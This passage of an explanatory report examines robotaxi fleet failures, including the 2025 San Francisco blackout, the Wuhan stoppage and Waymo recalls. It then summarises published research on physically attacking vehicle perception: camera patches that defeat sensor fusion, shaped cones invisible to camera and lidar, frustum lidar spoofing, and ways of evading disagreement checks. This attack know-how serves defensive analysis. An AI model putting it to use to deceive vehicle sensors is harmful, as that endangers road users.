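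A robotaxi fleet is more of a monoculture than the computers of 2003 were, because one company chooses the software for every car. But unlike a computer worm, which copies itself from machine to machine, a doctored sign can affect only the cars that drive past it, and it may fail on those if the light, angle or speed is wrong. Malicious software sent through a company's update system would be more like a worm.

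*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that shared software can do harm even without an attacker. In the paper's model, firms compete to hire from the same pool of candidates. A shared algorithm ranks candidates more accurately than a firm could alone, so each firm has reason to use it. But if they all use it, they share its mistakes, and together they may hire worse candidates than if each had relied on its own judgement. Carmakers could face a similar choice over a supplier's perception model, but the result doesn't carry over directly, because the harm in the model comes from competition over candidates, which has no clear equivalent on the road.

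Using more than one perception model would mainly reduce the chance that an attack works on the whole fleet, not the average number of vulnerable cars. Suppose a pattern has a 10% chance of working on any given model (again illustrative). If all 4,000 cars run one model, there is a 10% chance that all of them are vulnerable. If half run a second model with unrelated weaknesses, that chance falls to 1%, but there is an 18% chance that exactly half the cars are vulnerable. The expected number of vulnerable cars is 400 either way.

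Transfer of attacks between models removes much of the benefit of using two. If a pattern that works on one model has a 60% chance of working on the other, similar to the rates in Fernandez and colleagues' simulations, the chance that the whole fleet is vulnerable rises from 1% to 6%. The company would also have to test and maintain both models, and a repair to one might not fix the other.

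## Have fleets already failed together?

Driverless fleets have already failed together, sometimes many cars at once and sometimes one car after another. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars waiting at dark traffic lights across the city. In March 2026, about 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan in a single evening. Smaller groups of Waymo cars have made the same mistakes one after another, and two of them hit the same truck within minutes. No attack appears as a cause in the filings, recall reports or hearing records on these cases. In most of them, the cars detected what was in front of them, and something other than detection failed.

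### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car may also ask remote assistance staff to confirm that it is safe to go. It then waits at the junction until they answer.

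The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The first few hours passed without notable problems. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees robotaxi services in the state, Waymo (2026) said the trouble began at about 5 p.m., when requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number and answers slowed. Some cars stayed at junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. Waymo had begun recalling cars to their depots at about 3 p.m., because some of its own facilities had lost power too, and it suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

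Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, someone had to retrieve the car, which happened at least 63 times according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. SFCTA also reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have counted stops as cars, since some cars stopped more than once. Waymo says some of the stops were unrelated to dark traffic lights, so the number of cars that got stuck at dark junctions is unknown.

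At a conference with regulators on 9 January, Waymo's representative declined to give the number of stops, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company released the number three weeks later.

At least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, according to SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported from a hearing in March. At the hearing, a Waymo manager conceded that the company had not performed well, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

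The cars generally recognised the dark lights, so perception was not the main problem. The failure came from the confirmation requests, a precaution that Waymo introduced early in its deployment and that worked for a small fleet. The requests had caused no such trouble in smaller power cuts, but in a blackout this large, hundreds of cars needed the same few people at the same time.

### When requests outrun the staff

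Waymo had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to a post by Waymo (2026). The number at work on the night of the blackout may have been different. Suppose there are 70 and each request takes half a minute, which is an illustrative figure. The most they can clear is:

70 / 0.5 = 140 requests per minute

Delays stay short even when requests are close to that rate, so they give little warning of trouble. At 126 requests a minute, or 90% of capacity, a standard queueing model with random arrivals gives an average wait of about one second. At 200 a minute, the backlog grows by 60 every minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait more than four minutes. This may be why Waymo's cars coped for most of the afternoon and then ran into long delays within an hour.

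The backlog has a limit if cars don't send a second request while they wait. If all 829 cars in the area were waiting at once, the last would get its answer after about six minutes.

These illustrative numbers make the system look stronger than it was. If all 7,000 crossings had taken place between 5 and 6 p.m. and every one had led to a request, there would have been about 117 requests a minute, which 70 people could handle at half a minute each. In reality, the crossings were spread over a longer period and many needed no confirmation. Requests probably took much longer than half a minute, or many of the staff were busy with cars elsewhere. At an illustrative three minutes a request, 70 people would clear about 23 a minute, and the last of 829 waiting cars would wait more than half an hour.

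A stopped car can also cause other cars to stop by holding up the traffic behind it. That traffic may include other robotaxis, some of which may need help to get around it. Waymo's filing lists heavier congestion and erratic driving by other people among the possible reasons its cars stopped that evening. The same surge also delayed answers on the emergency hotline, so the people trying to clear the streets also had to wait.

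Waymo has since added an alert for surges in requests about dark traffic lights. Chinmay Jain, a product director at the company, said it can now notify the whole fleet of a regional power cut, so cars don't have to request help at each dark light (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). That should help in the next blackout, but a different hazard could still cause a similar surge.

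Outsiders can't tell how close such a system comes to its limit on a normal day. Seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, answered questions from US Senator Ed Markey about their remote staff, but none disclosed how often those staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

### The Wuhan stoppage

On 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go cars began stopping on roads in Wuhan at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026). Baidu had more than 1,000 of them in the city in late 2024. In a video cited by Reuters (2026), a traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected, but Internet Info Agency (2026) reports at most 100. If 100 is roughly right and the fleet hadn't changed much, about one car in ten stopped.

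During the Wuhan outage, some Baidu robotaxis stopped in the main lanes of an expressway and stayed there for more than half an hour. Stopping is the usual fallback, but in a fast lane it creates a new hazard. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, reports that passengers waited for hours and that videos showed other vehicles rear-ending stopped cars. Police reported no injuries.

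Help was slow to arrive here too. Passengers said the app showed their trips as running normally and that they couldn't reach customer service. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that a customer service representative didn't know of a wider fault and asked for a vehicle number. Handling each car as a separate case is badly suited to a problem that affects a hundred cars.

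Published accounts give little detail about the cause. Wuhan's police called the incident a "system failure" and said they were still investigating. According to EVMagz, Apollo Go's customer service staff told local media that there were network abnormalities. Unnamed experts cited by Internet Info Agency thought a broken communications link was likely. On 2 April, Caixin Global reported that Baidu had not explained the scale or the cause.

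A network fault, a fault on Baidu's servers or a bad software update could explain why cars in different places stopped on the same evening. The available accounts don't rule any of these out, and they contain no evidence of a deceptive object or signal.

### What Waymo's recall reports describe

US carmakers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), so Waymo's recall reports are public. Waymo writes these reports, and the causes in them are its own findings. In each of the four reports below, Waymo estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect.

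The earliest of the four is the closest to what a roadside attacker would want to achieve. On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up from behind and hit it. The tow truck didn't stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody.

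According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software could wrongly predict the motion of a vehicle being towed at a persistent angle, out of line with the tow truck. The cars detected the pickup but mispredicted its motion. Waymo (2024) began releasing a fix on 20 December, and all 444 affected vehicles had it by 12 January. That is quick for a software repair but far too slow to protect a second car arriving within minutes. Only a warning to nearby cars or an order to stop could have protected it.

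The school-bus failures began with a software update dated 20 August 2025, which most of Waymo's fleet received in mid-September. The update changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. Waymo's cars had long had features meant to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

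NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles and mentions 12 traffic citations but no collisions. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 incidents. Five of them happened after Waymo sent the district a letter on 5 November to reassure it about software updates. The fix reached the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November, so some of the cars in those five incidents may not have had it yet. But the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, has opened an investigation into similar incidents in Austin and a further one on 12 January, after the rollout. Either the fix was incomplete or more than one problem was causing the cars to pass school buses.

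Waymo's flooded-road recall followed a single incident on 20 April 2026, on a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car's software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and drove in anyway. The perception system worked correctly, and the error was in the planning software.

Waymo continued to have trouble with floods after its same-day restrictions. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that the company paused service in five cities in May. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that another car drove into a flooded street in Atlanta after the first countermeasures.

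An exceptional storm hit San Francisco on 18 November. The mayor counted at least five Waymo cars stuck on flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco* (2026), although the company had already reduced the number of cars on the road. One passenger said her car sat at a flooded junction for half an hour before remote staff moved it to the right-hand lane. It isn't clear whether the water disabled these cars or their software refused to drive through it. If the software refused, that was the opposite of the error in April, and a rule that keeps cars out of deep water may leave more of them stopped in the street. Waymo paused the service that morning, and again on 23 November before more storms arrived, according to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

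The construction-zone recall involved the most cars in related incidents. One car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix and entered planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes where work was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons, that the software failed to recognise the zone or that it gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. The first is a perception failure and the second a planning failure. The report doesn't specify how many cars made each error, or whether the five cars in Phoenix, or the seven in the Bay Area, all entered at the same place.

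All 3,871 affected vehicles had new software by 29 June. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three more Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone in California on 5 November. The next day, one tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic. The state then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway rides in every city. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no collisions or injuries.

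### Which layer failed, and in what pattern

The table counts the cars in known incidents, not the much larger number of vehicles under recall.

| Case | What failed | Cars involved | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towed truck, December 2023 | Prediction | 2 | Serial, at one object |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Prediction and planning | Unknown; 12 citations | Same error at different buses, over weeks |
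| San Francisco blackout, December 2025 | Remote assistance | Unknown; 829 in the area | Simultaneous |
| Wuhan, March 2026 | Unpublished; possibly communications | About 100 | Simultaneous |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Planning | 1 | Single incident |
| Construction zones, April and May 2026 | Perception, planning or both | At least 13 | Clustered, perhaps serial |
| San Francisco storm, November 2026 | Unclear | At least 5 | Simultaneous |

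The construction zones are the only case here in which the reports give a perception error as a possible cause. The 2026 recall over a car that stopped detecting a police officer also involved perception, but only in one car at one crash. Real-world evidence of perception failures across a fleet is therefore scarce, and none of it involves anything like a doctored sign.

In the largest events, the cause affected cars across a city. A power cut affected every junction in a district, and whatever happened in Wuhan involved cars on different roads. Mistakes at a single object or closure have involved far fewer cars. The towed-truck incident involved two, and the largest group to enter construction zones in one day was seven. But such mistakes may be harder to count, because an operator has to notice that separate incidents share a cause. Waymo identified the school-bus fault only in October,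 after engineers had begun to investigate a rise in incidents.

### Deliberate interference

In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco stopped robotaxis by putting traffic cones on the cars' bonnets. They did this to cars run by Waymo and by Cruise, which was then General Motors' robotaxi company. Each car stayed where it was until somebody removed the cone.

Like the roadside boxes in Wan and colleagues' tests, the cones caused no perception error. There really was an object on the bonnet, and driving off with it would have been unsafe. The protesters needed no knowledge of the software, but someone had to walk up to each car in plain view, so the number of stopped cars depended on the number of protesters.

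The records of the fleet failures described above show no malicious attack on perception. The known demonstrations on production cars, such as Tencent's lane stickers and Ma and colleagues' posters, came from researchers who published their work. Someone may still have tried to attack a working fleet. An incident report may look the same whether the car misread a doctored sign or a dirty one, particularly if someone removes the sign before investigators arrive.

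An attacker could in principle try to overload remote assistance by making many cars stop and ask for help. A power cut has this effect without deceiving any sensors. A single deceptive object would produce too few requests. If 200 of a fleet's cars passed it each day and every one asked for help, it would produce about eight requests an hour. The 70 operators in the earlier example can clear 8,400 an hour, so an attacker would need about a thousand such objects to reach that limit, or nearly 170 if each request took three minutes.

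### How stopped cars block a road network

Traffic can usually get around a stopped car on a road with several lanes, but the road closes when stopped cars line up across every lane. In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) calculated how often this would happen if a hack suddenly disabled many cars. Their calculation leaves out how the hack would work, so it applies to anything that stops cars at random places.

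The researchers first simulated a three-lane road on which drivers followed one another and changed lanes realistically. When they stopped some of the cars, the results fell into two groups: traffic still moved slowly in about 15% of simulations and didn't move at all in about 85%. The 85% isn't a forecast, because the simulations covered everything from no disabled cars to a road full of them. But the gap between the two groups suggests that the road closes suddenly, when stopped cars form a complete barrier, rather than filling up gradually as in an ordinary traffic jam. Physicists call the formation of such a connected barrier percolation.

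The probability of a barrier depends on the road's length L, its number of lanes ℓ, the number ρ of stopped cars per kilometre in each lane, and a distance s. This is the smallest distance between the centres of two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes that still lets another car pass between them. The researchers set s at 14 metres, or two car lengths including normal gaps in dense traffic.

If two cars stop at random points in neighbouring lanes, the probability that they are less than s apart is:

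q = (s / L) × (2 − s / L)

A barrier needs one stopped car in each lane, with each close enough to the next, so any given set of ℓ cars forms one with probability q^(ℓ−1). There are (Lρ)^ℓ such sets. If each set is treated as independent, the probability that at least one of them blocks the road is:

P = 1 − [1 − q^(ℓ−1)]^((Lρ)^ℓ)

Vivek and colleagues estimate that six stopped cars per kilometre in each lane, less than 5% of the cars in bumper-to-bumper traffic, have about a 60% chance of blocking a two-lane road. For a road one kilometre long, their formula gives 64% with two lanes but only 15% with three. One stopped car is enough to block a single-lane road. The formula closely matched the simulations, and it also worked when the researchers picked cars to "disable" from recordings of real traffic.

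They then applied it to a street map of Manhattan, marking each street as open or blocked according to its calculated probability. Below about 10 stopped cars per kilometre in each lane, only small areas were cut off. At about 13, the network broke into separate pieces of similar size, and above 20 almost every street was blocked. Access to hospitals and fire stations fell sharply once the network broke up. With about 2,500 stopped cars or fewer, more than 95% of streets across the island stayed open. But in one random run with 2,500, over 70% of the roads just south of Central Park were blocked.

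Today's robotaxi fleets are probably too small to break up a city's road network this way. If all 829 Waymo cars in the San Francisco blackout had stopped at once, spread over 1,000 kilometres of traffic lane (an illustrative length), there would have been about 0.8 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, roughly a sixteenth of the Manhattan threshold. A given kilometre of two-lane road would have had about a 2% chance of being blocked. In an earlier model, from Vivek, Yanni and colleagues' *Collective behavior and emergent risks* (2017), traffic flow fell substantially once disabled cars made up more than 10% to 20% of all vehicles. Waymo's share of San Francisco traffic is probably far smaller.

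The 2019 model covers only the first moments after the cars stop. It assumes that they never move again and that other drivers can't get past on the pavement or in the oncoming lane. Most of Waymo's stops in the blackout were temporary, so the model overstates how long they would have closed a road. It also leaves out the ordinary jams that build up behind a partial blockage, which would add to the disruption.

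Its assumption of random positions fits robotaxis poorly, because a shared cause tends to stop them in similar places. In the blackout, cars waited at junctions, where one vehicle can obstruct several directions of traffic. Two cars stopped side by side at the same doctored sign could close a two-lane road, even if the city had few other robotaxis.

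## Does combining sensors stop a physical attack?

Combining sensors can stop an attack that reaches only one of them, provided another sensor can measure the same thing. A sticker changes an object's colour but not its shape, so lidar can still detect a van that the sticker has hidden from the camera. But an attacker can shape an object to evade several detectors, or place false echoes where the camera already detects something. In many research models, a printed patch aimed only at the camera is enough to defeat the combined system. Combining sensors also can't correct an altered speed limit if only the camera can read the number.

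### What a second sensor adds

Suppose someone covers the back of a parked van with a pattern that makes the camera detector miss it. The lidar still receives echoes from the van's doors, at the right distance and in the right shape. If a separate detector processes those echoes, it should report the van.

Lidar can also expose a phantom object. If a poster lying on the road makes the camera detector report a car ten metres ahead, the laser pulses pass through the space where the car would be and hit the road behind it. The lidar has then measured empty space, which is stronger evidence against the car than a detector reporting nothing.

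Guesmi and Shafique point out that fusion assumes at least one sensor will usually provide reliable information. Even if that is true, the software still has to determine which sensor is reliable, because the one under attack isn't identified in advance.

Combining cameras with lidar gave a small benefit in one direct test. *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested an attack on six models that combine the two sensors and on one, BEVFormer, that uses cameras alone. The researchers digitally added a patch to a target object in recordings of real driving and left the lidar data unchanged. The fused models' average confidence score for the target fell by 79%, from 0.728 to 0.156, while BEVFormer's fell by 90%, from 0.955 to 0.095.

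These are different models, not one model tested with and without lidar, so something other than the lidar may explain the gap. The gap also may not matter on the road, because software that ignored detections below 0.3 (an illustrative threshold) would lose the target in both cases.

### How a camera patch gets past the lidar

This result is surprising because these models get most of their ordinary accuracy from lidar, so one might expect them to work despite a misleading camera image. One of them, UVTR, scored 0.362 out of 1 with cameras alone, 0.609 with lidar alone and 0.654 with both.

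The weakness comes from mixing the data inside the network, before it has identified any objects. In simplified form, the network combines a number a, taken from the image, with a number b, taken from the lidar:

c = w₁a + w₂b

The weights w₁ and w₂ come from training. If a patch changes a by Δ, the result becomes:

c + w₁Δ

The lidar's number is still correct, but it doesn't cancel the error, and the rest of the network uses the corrupted result. A small w₁ helps only if the attacker can't make Δ large enough to compensate. Training on ordinary driving data probably doesn't teach the network to ignore such values, because they rarely occur in that data.

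Some other designs depend even more on the camera. They run a camera detector first and then examine only the lidar points in the direction of each detected object. If a patch hides a van from the camera detector, the software never examines the van's lidar points.

Cheng and colleagues also measured which parts of the image each model was most sensitive to. They used an optimisation that could change any part of the image but was penalised for the area it changed, so it concentrated on the places where changes did the most damage. Four of the fused models were sensitive mainly to changes on the objects themselves, while the two versions of BEVFusion were sensitive to changes across the whole scene, including the road.

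The researchers then tested patches on the road as well as on objects. Both columns use a scale from 0 to 1, but the first gives the confidence score for one target and the second gives the detection accuracy for all objects in the scene.

| Model | Target's score, without and with a patch on it | Accuracy, without and with a patch on the road |
|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.655 → 0.070 | 0.758 → 0.759 |
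| DeepInteraction | 0.658 → 0.110 | 0.807 → 0.808 |
| UVTR | 0.894 → 0.189 | 0.850 → 0.862 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.734 → 0.177 | 0.724 → 0.716 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.714 → 0.219 | 0.886 → 0.553 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.712 → 0.168 | 0.824 → 0.353 |
| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 0.955 → 0.095 | 0.519 → 0.514 |

The road patch reduced BEVFusion-PKU's accuracy for pedestrians from 0.990 to 0.242. It had almost no effect on the camera-only model, so adding lidar doesn't guarantee better resistance to every camera attack. But each road patch was designed for one scene in which the car was stopped, as it might be at a junction. The results don't show that a patch would work on a car approaching at speed.

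In a more physical test, the researchers photographed people on a closed road and put the photographs into 30 frames of recorded driving data. The pedestrians' average score was 0.672 without the patch and 0.217 with it, so the patch still worked after being printed and photographed. But the lidar points came from the original recording, in which different people stood in similar positions, so the test doesn't show that the patch would fool a complete car.

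### One object that escapes both sensors

Late fusion avoids this mixing because the camera and lidar detectors work separately until each has produced a result. A patch that fools the camera detector has no effect on the lidar detector. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, overcame this limit by changing an object's shape, which affects both where the laser points land and how the object looks in an image.

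They started with a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and adjusted its surface. In simplified form, the optimisation is:

minimise the average over t of [camera score + lidar score] + λ × roughness

The scores are the two detectors' confidence that the object is there, and t covers different positions and angles. The roughness term keeps the surface smooth enough to print, and λ sets the weight of that term. Each point on the surface can move at most two centimetres in each direction. The attack counts as a success only if both detectors miss the object, in which case no rule for settling disagreements between them can recover it.

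The researchers had full access to two lidar detectors and two camera detectors from Apollo and Autoware, which are open-source driving systems. They tested four pairings of the detectors on a cone, a bench and a child's toy car. Each type of object was placed digitally in 100 recorded road scenes, seven metres ahead, which is roughly the braking distance from 25 mph. The detectors found the unaltered objects in every scene. The altered cones and benches escaped both detectors every time, and the altered toy cars escaped 91% to 97% of the time, depending on the pairing.

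Random dents of similar size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so the optimisation caused the effect rather than the amount of damage. Objects designed for one pairing also evaded detection by the other pairings about 75% of the time on average. But some of the pairings shared a detector, so this is only weak evidence that the attack would work on a car with entirely different software.

The physical tests were less complete. Using a lidar on a real car, the researchers compared a specially shaped 75-centimetre cube with an ordinary one. The lidar detector found the shaped cube in one of 108 frames and the ordinary cube in 84 of 99. They lost access to the car before they could also test a camera. They then tested a small model cone on a paper road, using a phone camera and a lidar. Both detectors missed the cone at 18 of 20 positions, and at 17 of 20 when the researchers replaced the lidar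 detector with one they had not used to design the cone. At full scale, those positions would be 3 to 3.5 metres from the sensors, too close for a car at normal speed to stop.

In a simulator, a car running Apollo at 30 km/h hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and always stopped for a normal one. This shows that the attack can succeed at the system level in simulation, with full access to the software, but not that it can do so on a real road. The study also covered only late fusion, whereas Cheng and colleagues tested only networks that mix the data earlier. Neither study shows which design is safer overall.

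Radar might have detected the cone, but Cao and colleagues didn't test it, and they point out that an object's shape also affects radar echoes. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and co-workers, 2024) targets camera, lidar and radar. According to a survey by Khan and colleagues, the attack uses adversarial objects, including reflective ones, to interfere with all three sensors at the same time and get past redundancy checks. It is the only one of the survey's 48 studies listed as targeting all three. Adding a third sensor therefore makes an attack harder, but a single object might still deceive them all.

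An altered cone left in the road could cause a serial failure. Unlike a spoofed echo, though, the cone still reflects laser pulses, which the lidar detector fails to recognise as an object. A simpler check for anything solid above the road surface might therefore catch it, but might also stop the car for a tall weed or spray from a wet road.

Cao and colleagues also tried filtering the sensor data to smooth out small irregularities, which reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 66% without affecting detection of a normal cone. In a separate test, they retrained a camera detector on altered objects, which reduced the success rate to 69%. An attacker who could place several cones would still have a good chance of succeeding against either defence.

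### False echoes that match the camera

An attack on lidar alone can succeed if the false echoes are consistent with the camera image. A camera measures an object's direction but not its distance, so the box a detector draws around a car in the image corresponds to a frustum, a region of space that starts at the camera and widens with distance. An attacker can place false lidar points inside that region, in front of the real car or behind it, and both detectors then report something in the same direction.

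Late fusion often compares the lidar's box with the camera's box by how much they overlap in the image. Suppose a real car is 40 metres away and the false points suggest a car of the same size 30 metres away, on the same line of sight. An object's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so the smaller box covers this fraction of the larger one:

(30 / 40)² ≈ 56%

A rule that requires at least 50% overlap would treat the two boxes as one car. If the false car were 20 metres away, the overlap would be 25% and the rule would reject it. These numbers are illustrative. An overlap check limits how far an attacker can shift a car, but it can still allow a shift large enough to affect braking. The vehicle could brake too early if the false car appeared in front of the real one, or too late if false points behind the real car replaced the correct detection.

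Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) call this a frustum attack in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*. The attack uses only tens of false points and requires no knowledge of the perception software. They tested it on three kinds of lidar-only model and five fusion models, and it could compromise every kind. The fusion models combined their data at different stages, including during tracking, so the weakness isn't confined to early or late fusion.

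Baidu's Apollo was among the systems vulnerable to this kind of lidar attack. Cheng and colleagues suggest this was because Apollo gives lidar results more weight than camera results. Giving lidar more weight protects the car against a patch on a van but leaves it more exposed to a laser beside the road. Random timing and coded pulses reduce that exposure, and a laser reaches only one car at a time.

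### How few studies attack fusion

Researchers have tested fused systems far less often than single sensors. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies and found attacks on the raw data going into the system in 41, on later processing in seven and on the fusion stage in six. Some attacks fall into more than one group, so the numbers add up to more than 48. The altered cone, for example, changes the raw sensor data to defeat fusion.

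By another count in the same survey, seven of the studies attack fused systems. Two concern how a car works out its position, so only five concern object detection, including the studies by Cheng, Cao, Hallyburton and Zhu and their co-workers described above. Evidence about fusion therefore comes from a few research groups and a small set of models, none of them known to match the software in a commercial robotaxi.

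The survey's figures on defences are inconsistent. Khan and colleagues state that 16 of the 48 studies introduce defences designed for fused systems, and that about 75% propose no defence or only a narrow one. But if 16 studies have such defences, the remainder is 67%, not 75%. The 16 studies marked in their table are the ones that propose fusion as a defence, such as adding lidar to a camera system. The table doesn't record whether a study offers a way to protect fusion from attack. Khan and colleagues also note that these papers offer no evidence that the fusion they recommend would stop the attack they discovered. The number of tested defences for fused systems is therefore probably well below 16.

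Khan and colleagues also propose an attack in which an infrared laser projects a pedestrian into the camera's view while false lidar points appear in the same place. They tested it only in simulation, by pasting a picture of a pedestrian into a recorded image and adding a matching cluster of points to the lidar data. The software reported a pedestrian with a confidence score of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene.

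That is a single example with no success rate, and it leaves out the hardest parts of a real attack. Car cameras have filters that block most infrared light, so the laser would have to be strong enough to get through the filter without washing out the picture. The survey estimates that the false image and the false points would also have to appear within 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other. A car at 50 km/h travels 70 centimetres in 50 milliseconds, more than the width of a pedestrian.

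It isn't clear that the test involved fusion. The researchers used PointPillars, which they describe elsewhere in the same survey as a lidar detector. If it used only the lidar points, the pasted picture had no effect on the result. The simulation supports the claim that software will accept a good enough fake, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone could produce one on a road.

### Signs and lights that only a camera can read

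Fusion can check a result only if another sensor measures the same thing. Lidar can confirm that there is a flat plate on a pole, and perhaps that it has eight sides, but it can't reliably read the number on a speed limit sign. Neither lidar nor radar can tell a red light from a green one. For these tasks, a car with cameras, lidar and radar has to rely on its cameras alone.

A detailed map can fill part of the gap because it may record the locations and contents of permanent signs. The table shows, in general terms, what each source could be used to check.

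| Camera error | Could lidar or radar reveal it? | Could a map reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a vehicle or pedestrian | Yes | No |
| Takes a flat picture for a vehicle | Yes | No |
| Follows a false lane line | Only weakly, as paint has almost no height | Often |
| Misses or misreads a permanent sign | No | Yes, if the map is up to date |
| Misreads a temporary sign | No | Rarely |
| Misreads a traffic light's colour | No | No, though it can show that there is a light |

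A map defends better against attacks that hide a sign than against attacks that add a fake one. If the map contains a stop sign that the camera can't detect, the car can stop anyway with little downside. But if the camera detects a stop sign that isn't on the map, the car can't safely ignore it, because road workers may have put it there that morning. Under a cautious rule, the car would obey whichever is stricter, the map or the camera. This would defeat stickers that hide a stop sign or turn a 30 km/h limit into an 80, but a fake stop sign or a fake 5 km/h limit would still work.

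A car has fewer chances to err on the side of caution at traffic lights. The map can tell the car to expect a light, so the car can slow down if the camera finds none. But the map doesn't show the light's current color, so it can't reveal when the camera mistakes red for green. The car could check the camera's reading against the behavior of other traffic or against a second camera that runs different software. Some traffic lights also broadcast their state by radio, which would give the car a separate source of information.

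### Checking one sensor against another

A car can also use disagreement between its sensors as a warning. If the lidar detector keeps reporting a van that the camera detector can't find, something may be wrong with the camera, its software or the van's paintwork. The difficulty is that detectors disagree in ordinary driving too. In the road test by Cao and colleagues, the lidar detector missed an ordinary cube in 15 of 99 frames. Suppose two detectors each miss a particular object in 5% of frames, independently of each other. They will disagree about it in this share of frames:

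2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5%

An alarm that sounded at every disagreement between sensors would be useless because it would give too many false alarms. Waiting for five disagreements in a row would reduce these to about one in 130,000 sets of five frames if the frames were independent, but real misses come in clumps, so the rate would be higher. At ten frames a second, the wait would also take half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels seven metres.

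A car that detects a conflict between its sensors still has to decide what to do. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2021 detection method by Quinonez and co-workers that could use such conflicts to raise an alert, but note that it remains unclear which sensor the car should then trust. Slowing down whenever either sensor reports an obstacle protects against most attacks that hide obstacles, but it also lets an attacker stop the car by deceiving just one sensor.

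Disagreement checks work best against attackers who have ignored them. The altered cone causes no disagreement because both detectors miss it, and a frustum attack keeps the disagreement within the range that the software tolerates. An attacker who knows about a check can include it in the optimisation, with μ setting how much it matters:

minimise L_attack + μ × disagreement

Here L_attack falls as the attack comes closer to its goal. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that adapted attacks can also defeat the kinds of input filter they tested. A defence's success rate therefore means little unless the researchers measured it against an attack designed to defeat that defence.

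Even so, each extra check limits what the attacker can do. For example, false lidar points might place a parked car 30 metres away when it is really 40 metres away. After the self-driving car moves ten metres closer, the parked car's camera image will be 1.33 times as wide, but it would be 1.5 times as wide if the distance had really gone from 30 metres to 20. Software could detect the mismatch by comparing the growth of the image with the change in lidar distance.

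An attacker could adapt by always placing the false points at three-quarters of the true distance, so that the growth rates match. But the false car would then get only 7.5 metres closer for every ten metres the self-driving car travelled, as if it were driving away at a quarter of the self-driving car's speed. Radar measures speed directly and would show that the car ahead was stationary, so the attacker would have to spoof the radar as well.

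## How much does redundancy help when failures are not independent?

Suppose a car has two perception channels, such as cameras and lidar, and each misses an obstacle once in 10,000 cases. If their failures are independent, the chance that both miss it is:

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

But whatever made one channel fail may affect the other too. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In the worst case the channels always fail together, so the chance that both fail stays at 1 in 10,000 and the second channel adds nothing. How much redundancy helps depends on where a real car falls between these two figures.

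### Mobileye's two systems

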